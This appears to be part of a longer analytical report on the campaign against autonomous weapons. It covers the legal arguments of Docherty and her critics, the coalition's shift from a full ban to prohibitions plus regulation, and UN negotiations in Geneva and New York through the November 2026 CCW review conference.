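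As the phrase "meaningful human control" caught on, it became less precise. In 2014, *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people were already leaving out "over individual attacks". Without those words, a state could support human control and mean only that its engineers had designed the weapon carefully. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says that whatever consensus existed rested on an idea whose practical meaning nobody knew. That may be acceptable at the start of negotiations, but a military lawyer has to be able to tell from a treaty whether, for example, three days is too long for a weapon to operate over a city.

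### Docherty's legal case

Docherty has worked on humanitarian disarmament since 2001 and has investigated civilian casualties in places including Iraq, Lebanon and Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's staff page, *Bonnie Docherty*, lists her as senior arms adviser in its Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division. She is also a lecturer at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, where she directs the Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative. Human Rights Watch and the clinic jointly published her main reports on autonomous weapons.

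Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) relied chiefly on distinction and proportionality, the two duties that Sharkey had discussed. A soldier has to understand what a person intends to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. The report concluded that robots would not be able to do this.

It also considered protections that do not come from law. Although a robot feels no anger, it also feels no compassion, so a dictator could use it against his own people without worrying that it would refuse. Leaders might also go to war more readily if they risked fewer soldiers' lives.

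A contributor to Lawfare, an American national security site, thought that the report had the legal argument backwards and that a ban might itself weaken distinction and proportionality. Arkin's objection was similar.

In Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), Docherty next asked who would be held responsible if an autonomous weapon killed civilians and nobody had intended it. This argument depends less on the weapon's accuracy than her previous major argument did.

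A commander who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to murder civilians would be directly responsible, and a court could convict him. Without that intention, prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, which makes superiors liable if they knew, or should have known, that a subordinate was committing a crime and failed to prevent or punish it. But a robot cannot have criminal intent, so it cannot be a subordinate who commits a crime. Even if a court ignored that problem, the commander might not have foreseen the attack or been able to stop it, and punishing the robot would be pointless.

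Programmers and manufacturers would usually escape criminal punishment for similar reasons. Victims could sue, but Docherty found that American law gives the military and its contractors broad immunity. Even without that immunity, victims would have to prove that very complicated software was defective. A no-fault scheme could compensate them without such proof, but it would not identify or punish anyone. In an article for the Budapest Business Journal, *Killer Robots and the Laws of Man*, she summed up the finding that in most cases nobody would be legally responsible.

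Roff and Moyes were more optimistic about accountability. They thought part of the difficulty came from treating the weapon like a soldier. If it is a tool, a court can ask whether the person who launched it acted properly. Roff compared advanced autonomous weapons with the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, whose handlers could be held responsible for failing to train them. States could also hold commanders liable for recklessness. So the gap Docherty found is a good reason for new accountability rules, but it does not by itself show that only a complete ban would close it.

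Docherty's 2018 report, *Heed the Call*, relied on the Martens clause, a provision in several treaties on the laws of war. Where no specific agreement applies, the clause still protects people under established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Docherty argued that autonomous weapons would violate the principles of humanity because they lack compassion and cannot respect human life or dignity. She cited opposition to the weapons among the public, experts and governments as evidence of the public conscience.

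Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself, and public conscience is hard to measure. Carpenter's 2013 survey helped campaigners somewhat by finding the strongest opposition among active-duty troops, but all her respondents were American. The clause is probably more useful for arguing that a treaty is needed than for replacing one.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the case from war to policing. International human rights law applies in peacetime too, and it allows police to kill only as a last resort to protect life. An officer may be able to calm an armed person instead of shooting. At a protest, a machine might mistake a gas mask or a mock weapon for a threat, and fear of the machine might keep people at home. The report warns that developers would probably need mass surveillance to collect training data, which would violate the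 right to privacy.

In one of its examples, a researcher tested an AI model that an autonomous weapon could use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. More training data only increased its confidence. This is a useful warning about training, though one model's mistake does not show that every later model will repeat it.

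Like Asaro's principle, the report's argument about dignity would hold even if the machines made no mistakes. According to this argument, killing someone respects their worth only if whoever makes the decision can understand what a human life is and what its loss means. The report's objection to digital dehumanisation is based on the same reasoning.

### Do existing law and weapons reviews suffice?

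The British government told Parliament in March 2013 that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, so it had no plans to call for a ban. There is a reasonable case for this view, since attacks on civilians are illegal whichever weapon an army uses. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol, from which the British group took its name, also requires states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful. A proper review should reject any weapon that its users could not direct at lawful targets.

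The group replied that if Britain thought fully autonomous weapons were illegal, it should support a treaty that said so. If Britain thought they could be legal, the group argued, existing law did not provide the protection campaigners wanted.

It also had doubts about the reviews, because governments carry them out themselves and Britain does not publish its own. Moyes added that a review tests a weapon against rules about attacks, so it will protect fewer people if autonomous weapons gradually widen what counts as an attack. But he did not want to abolish reviews. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) considers how stronger national reviews could help put a future rule on human control into practice.

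Moyes's reading of the protocol is plausible, but the text is ambiguous, because a commander who sends a weapon over a city for three days has also, in some sense, planned an attack. This is a good argument for a more specific rule.

### From one ban to two bans and regulation

The coalition originally demanded a pre-emptive ban on all "fully autonomous weapons". UNA-UK (2018), the British United Nations association and a coalition member, still described the demand that way five years after the launch. In November 2019 the coalition published an outline of a treaty that combined prohibitions with rules for other systems.

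The version of the rules in *A Hazard to Human Rights* begins with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It then bans autonomous weapons that target people, along with those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to rules about what operators must understand, how predictable the weapon must be, where and for how long it may operate, and what it may target. Most of this comes directly from the list that Roff and Moyes drew up in 2016.

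Three examples show how the demand would work:

| Weapon | Likely treatment under the current demand |
|---|---|
| A sentry gun that detects people and fires by itself | Banned, however accurate it is |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Allowed with limits and supervision |
| An anti-vehicle weapon searching a city for three days | Banned if nobody can meaningfully control it; otherwise, limits on area and time should rule out this use |

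The change made the demand more practical. Campaigners no longer have to prove that a weapon is "fully" autonomous, and governments could keep their missile defences and still join the treaty. This answers much of Horowitz and Scharre's objection to rules that would outlaw accepted weapons. The ban on targeting people also avoids a continuing argument about how good the software is.

The coalition gave up a simpler message and some protection against abuse. In *Mind the Gap*, Docherty had argued against regulation because armies would be tempted to break the limits once they owned the weapons. She pointed out that defenders of cluster munitions used to describe attacks on lone targets in the desert, but even generally responsible armies went on to use these weapons widely in populated areas. She also warned that repressive governments might remove the restrictions from the software. These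 warnings still apply to every weapon the coalition would now allow.

The ban on targeting people is also hard to apply to weapons that target vehicles, because they kill the people inside without formally targeting them. If the vehicle is a school bus, whether the passengers are protected depends on how strict the regulations are and whether the army follows them.

### Acheson's case against military AI

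Ray Acheson directs Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme, which reports on UN disarmament meetings and archives what governments and campaigners say at them. Acheson supports action against autonomous weapons but wants to go further and prohibit all military and police use of AI.

Acheson argues, from a feminist perspective, that armed forces have long associated masculinity with domination and emotional detachment, and that a weapon that kills without anyone facing the victim takes that detachment further. Militaries have also treated men of fighting age as probable combatants because of their sex. Acheson considers this a form of gender-based violence, which software could repeat on a much larger scale.

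*A Hazard to Human Rights* makes a narrower version of this point, warning that a system trained on military records might learn to identify men as combatants. It suggests that a human operator could notice the bias and correct it. Acheson trusts the operator less, because the operator may share the bias and works for the institution that produced it.

The anti-militarist part of the argument is even further from the coalition's position. Acheson sees the violence of armies and police forces as the central problem, and AI as giving them more power to commit it. Keeping a person in control does not solve that problem, since people have always controlled wars. The coalition's proposed treaty would allow some autonomous weapons under proper human control, and would not by itself ban software that recommends targets to a human commander.

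The coalition has moved closer to Acheson's concerns since it widened its work under van Rooijen. Human Rights Watch has also taken up the broader subject. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes its more than a decade of work on the consequences of removing meaningful human control from decisions about force. Acheson's proposal, a complete prohibition, avoids the difficult question of how much human control is enough. But it would also cover translation and aircraft maintenance, and few governments that already use AI for such work are likely to accept it.

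## What have its leaders achieved at the United Nations?

The coalition's leaders helped put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda within seven months of the London launch, and large majorities in the General Assembly have since voted for resolutions on the subject. But no treaty negotiations have begun. In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva agreed only on two more years of talks, which might not produce binding rules.

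### Eight years in Geneva

In November 2013 the members of the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. That was a quick start for a UN disarmament body. Wareham's new coalition had lobbied for it, and was helped by Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who in May 2013 had asked states to stop developing the weapons until they agreed on rules.

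The CCW's 2016 review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. In 2019 the group produced eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the next review conference, in December 2021, would authorise negotiations. When it did not, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots issued a press release accusing the United States, Russia and a few others of using the consensus rule to "hold the majority of states hostage".

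Wareham, Moyes and Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, all concluded that if the CCW could not produce a treaty, willing states should negotiate one elsewhere, as they had for landmines. According to the press release, there was new hope that these negotiations would start in 2022, but they still have not begun.

### The turn to New York

Campaigners and friendly governments turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto and over 60 members do not belong to the CCW. Austria tabled the first resolution on autonomous weapons in autumn 2023, and campaigners lobbied 171 states before the vote. The First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, passed it by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions.

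In that resolution, states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to report on governments' views. The United Nations published the report in 2024, including a joint reply from 22 Latin American and Iberian countries. The next resolution, 79/62, led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 countries attended. As WZDM reported, Guterres used the occasion to repeat his 2026 deadline for binding rules.

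The committee votes first and the full Assembly some weeks later, so each resolution has two results:

| Year | Votes in favour, First Committee | Votes in favour, full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161 | 166 (Resolution 79/62) |
| 2025 | 156 | 164 (Resolution 80/57) |
| 2026 | 163 (29 October) | Vote usually follows in December |

Small changes in these vote totals mean little, because they depend partly on which delegations are present. Changes in which countries vote against the resolutions matter more. The United States voted for Austria's resolution in 2023 but against the one in 2025.

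The UN General Assembly can commission reports, hold meetings and show how isolated the opponents are. It can also open treaty negotiations. In December 2016 it voted to start talks on banning nuclear weapons, and states adopted a treaty seven months later. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. So far, none of the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons has opened negotiations.

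### Three plans for the 2026 conference

Meanwhile, CCW members gave the expert group in Geneva a new job in 2023, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

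In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A November working paper (United Nations, 2025) lists 44 supporters of the statement, including France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan. Their support was an advance for the campaign because several of these countries have large arms industries.

The coalition had less success at the final session. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to make sure the text was "only strengthened, not cut down or weakened". The group adopted its report by consensus in early September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down". Van Rooijen blamed the United States, Russia and their allies, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

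Governments then put forward rival plans for the review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty.

Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the CCW committee, proposed a slower timetable, which Løvold describes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States wanted no binding rules.

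| Plan | Time for talks | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | 25 days in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five more years | Non-binding instrument |
| Adopted in November | 2027 and 2028 | Instrument of undecided legal status |

In a working paper that Edwards summarised, the United States argued that non-binding rules would be quicker to adopt and to update as the technology changed, and would avoid separate legal regimes for countries that had ratified a treaty and those that had not. It also argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions could reduce the risk to civilians.

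The last claim resembles Arkin's old argument and may be right about some weapons, but it does not answer Asaro's moral objection. The main argument for the rules, that states can adopt them quickly, is also weaker than it seems, because five years is a long time to spend on them.

### Five days and a night in Geneva

The conference opened on 16 November 2026, but Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's speaking rights, according to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that delegates never formally adopted an agenda and worked informally all week. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* had described states using similar tactics at earlier meetings, where they refused to confirm the rules of procedure or insisted on informal sessions to prevent substantial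 debate.

Even so, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week, and about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes what happened to the text afterward.

By Thursday evening, all the main parts of the draft were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. That night, the treaty's supporters also gave up the protocol and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

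At about two in the morning, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

The final mandate directs the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The legal news service Jurist reported that states will not decide whether to make the instrument a binding protocol until the group has finished drafting it. Russia had argued during the week that existing law governs autonomous weapons.

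Many European governments wanted more than this, though they did not act as a single bloc. Austria, Belgium and Ireland had sponsored the fastest plan. Switzerland, which had joined the 2025 statement in favour of negotiations, presided over the conference and defended the compromise. Its ambassador, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the next stage should settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

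Van Rooijen said that "delaying the creation of a legally binding instrument puts civilians and humanity at risk". Coyle, now deputy director for arms at Human Rights Watch, called the outcome disappointing. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more positive, calling the agreement a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) that the outcome "could have been much worse".

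The diplomat has a point, since Washington had asked for five years and a promise that the result would not be binding, and it received neither, although Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. The 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, while the new one covers an instrument. Still, this is a small gain for three years' work, and any member can block the text in 2028, even one that helped write it.

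### How many states support a treaty?

Sources differ on how many states support binding rules on autonomous weapons and on what counts as support. Midway through the conference, the coalition published a list titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist described the same 98 as states "supporting or open to negotiating" one, which is a looser test. Reuters reported that around 100 states supported binding rules.

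The coalition's larger figure, 130, counts states worldwide. It must include some outside the CCW, because the CCW has only 128 members and at least three of them oppose binding rules. The coalition's researchers go by what governments have said, so a state can be counted without signing anything, offering to host talks or promising to join. No outside body certifies the total.

Over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. This third count is smaller but probably more useful, because these states have committed to a next step, which gives a better idea of how many delegations might join the negotiations.

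The Assembly's votes do not belong in any of these lists. The 163 states that supported the resolution in October 2026 include more than 30 that the coalition does not count as supporters of a treaty. Van Rooijen has said that only about a dozen states oppose one. That leaves several dozen governments that have taken neither side, and the campaign has to win over many of them because it needs a broad treaty.

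### Did the coalition make the difference?

The coalition was one of several influences on these events. It could not table a resolution itself, because only governments can. Austria tabled one and also hosted the Vienna conference of April 2024. In Geneva, Brazil organised the joint statement and the Netherlands wrote the draft text.

As UN Secretary-General, Guterres could address every government at once. In October 2023 he and the president of the ICRC jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Diplomats worked towards that deadline for the next three years, though states have missed it. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor may care less about the subject.

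The ICRC matters because governments treat it as a guardian of the laws of war, and because it works confidentially with armies that would not talk to campaigners. In May 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or are too unpredictable, and regulating the rest, which is close to the coalition's demand. In 2026 the ICRC asked the expert group to pass on its complete draft as the basis for negotiating a binding instrument in 2027. The coalition wanted this too.

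Because the coalition and the ICRC agree, it is hard to credit either one. In November 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for bans on weapons that target people and on those that nobody can adequately understand or control. He could have taken the idea from the ICRC, the coalition or both. But the coalition's version dates from 2019, before the ICRC's, and Moyes's language of human control is older than both.

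The coalition's clearest contribution has been persistence. Ambassadors usually move on after a few years, while Wareham, Moyes, Asaro and Docherty have worked on this for over a decade. They and the coalition's members have kept records, briefed new delegations and lobbied governments that would otherwise have had no policy. This work may explain some of the votes in New York, where many small states have no specialist on autonomous weapons. There is no good way to tell how many of the 164 committee votes in 2023 came from the coalition's lobbying of 171 states, because Austria was also lobbying and most governments favour disarmament resolutions anyway.

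The coalition has had very little visible effect on the states that make autonomous weapons. The United States is further from the coalition's position than it was in 2023.

### Does the landmine model fit?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer predicted some of this trouble in 2021. They compared the coalition with the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, whose strategy it had borrowed.

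Autonomous weapons are harder to define than landmines, which everybody can recognise. An army can add autonomy to a drone, a ship or a missile, so attempts to ban such weapons as a category soon lead to disputes over definitions.

Rosert and Sauer also thought the coalition relied too heavily on the claim that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers. That claim could become false as the technology improved. They recommended that campaigners put human dignity first and ask for a positive duty to keep human control over the use of force.

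The coalition has answered these critics mainly by changing in the direction they recommended, through its 2019 treaty outline and its emphasis on digital dehumanisation. The outline predates their article, so the coalition had evidently noticed some of the problems itself. This part of the critique now applies better to the campaign of 2013 than to the present one.

The landmine treaty put pressure even on countries that refused to join, because using mines became embarrassing. That worked partly because a mine in the ground is easy to identify. After a drone strike, investigators may find only wreckage, which may not show whether a person or the software chose the target. A government that stayed outside a treaty on autonomous weapons could deny using them, and the denial would often be hard to disprove.

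Armies also value autonomy more than they valued anti-personnel mines. Jamming in Ukraine cuts the link between drones and their pilots, so a weapon that can finish an attack alone has an obvious advantage. The ICRC's advocacy paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, describes these weapons as "already a reality". This makes rules more urgent but also gives more governments a reason to refuse them.

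### The case for leaving the CCW

After the November conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about the issue would have to pursue it elsewhere. A few governments could invite the others to independent talks, as Norway did in the Oslo Process that led to the cluster munition treaty, or the General Assembly could vote to open negotiations under UN rules. Russia could decline to join either process, but it could not prevent the other states from negotiating.

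The CCW's record alone is a strong argument for leaving. The talks are in their fourteenth year, and one delegation was able to remove the word "negotiate" at three in the morning. A treaty without the major military powers could still set a standard, guide exports and bind the many smaller states that might otherwise buy cheap autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots has leaned toward leaving for some time. In 2025, it asked states to start negotiations "with all those who are willing to do so".

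But the coalition cannot assume that its supporters would follow it into talks outside the CCW. The 42 countries Brazil spoke for in 2025 offered to negotiate "within the CCW". Some of them may want a treaty only if their allies and rivals also accept it, and France or Germany might well be reluctant to join talks that the United States was boycotting. Rauf thinks a new Oslo Process depends on whether the next two years produce anything and, if they don't, whether the majority is willing to act.

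Governments have moved a treaty from consensus talks to a General Assembly vote before. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days, three weeks before the coalition's launch in London. If the expert group completes a draft by 2028 and one state blocks it, governments could try the same thing. But the text would have to be worth adopting, and Russia and the United States will help write it.
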